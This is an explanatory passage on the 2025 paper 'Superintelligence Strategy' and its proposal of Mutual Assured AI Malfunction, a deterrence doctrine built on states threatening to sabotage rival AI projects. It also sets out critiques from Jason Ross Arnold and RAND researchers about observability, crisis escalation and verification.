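"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage already deters states from seeking dominance through AI, because AI projects are easy to damage and no great power would let another become dominant. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It recommends that governments make the threat more stable by explaining which actions would provoke which response, and by building large data centres away from cities. MAIM's great attraction is that it needs no treaty and works between governments that distrust each other.

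The nuclear comparison is weak in one important respect. A nuclear power retaliates after an obvious attack, but MAIM requires a state to act before its rival succeeds, on uncertain evidence about software. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem. A government might miss a breakthrough that needed little computing power, or attack a project that posed no threat. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND warned that threats to attack AI projects could make a crisis more dangerous, and doubted that attacks would reliably stop work spread over many sites.

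Deterrence therefore requires much of the same information as an agreement. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept this, and suggest more transparency and even inspections to avoid mistaken attacks. Some fear of sabotage could help persuade governments to negotiate, but it would also give them a reason to hide their data centres, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.
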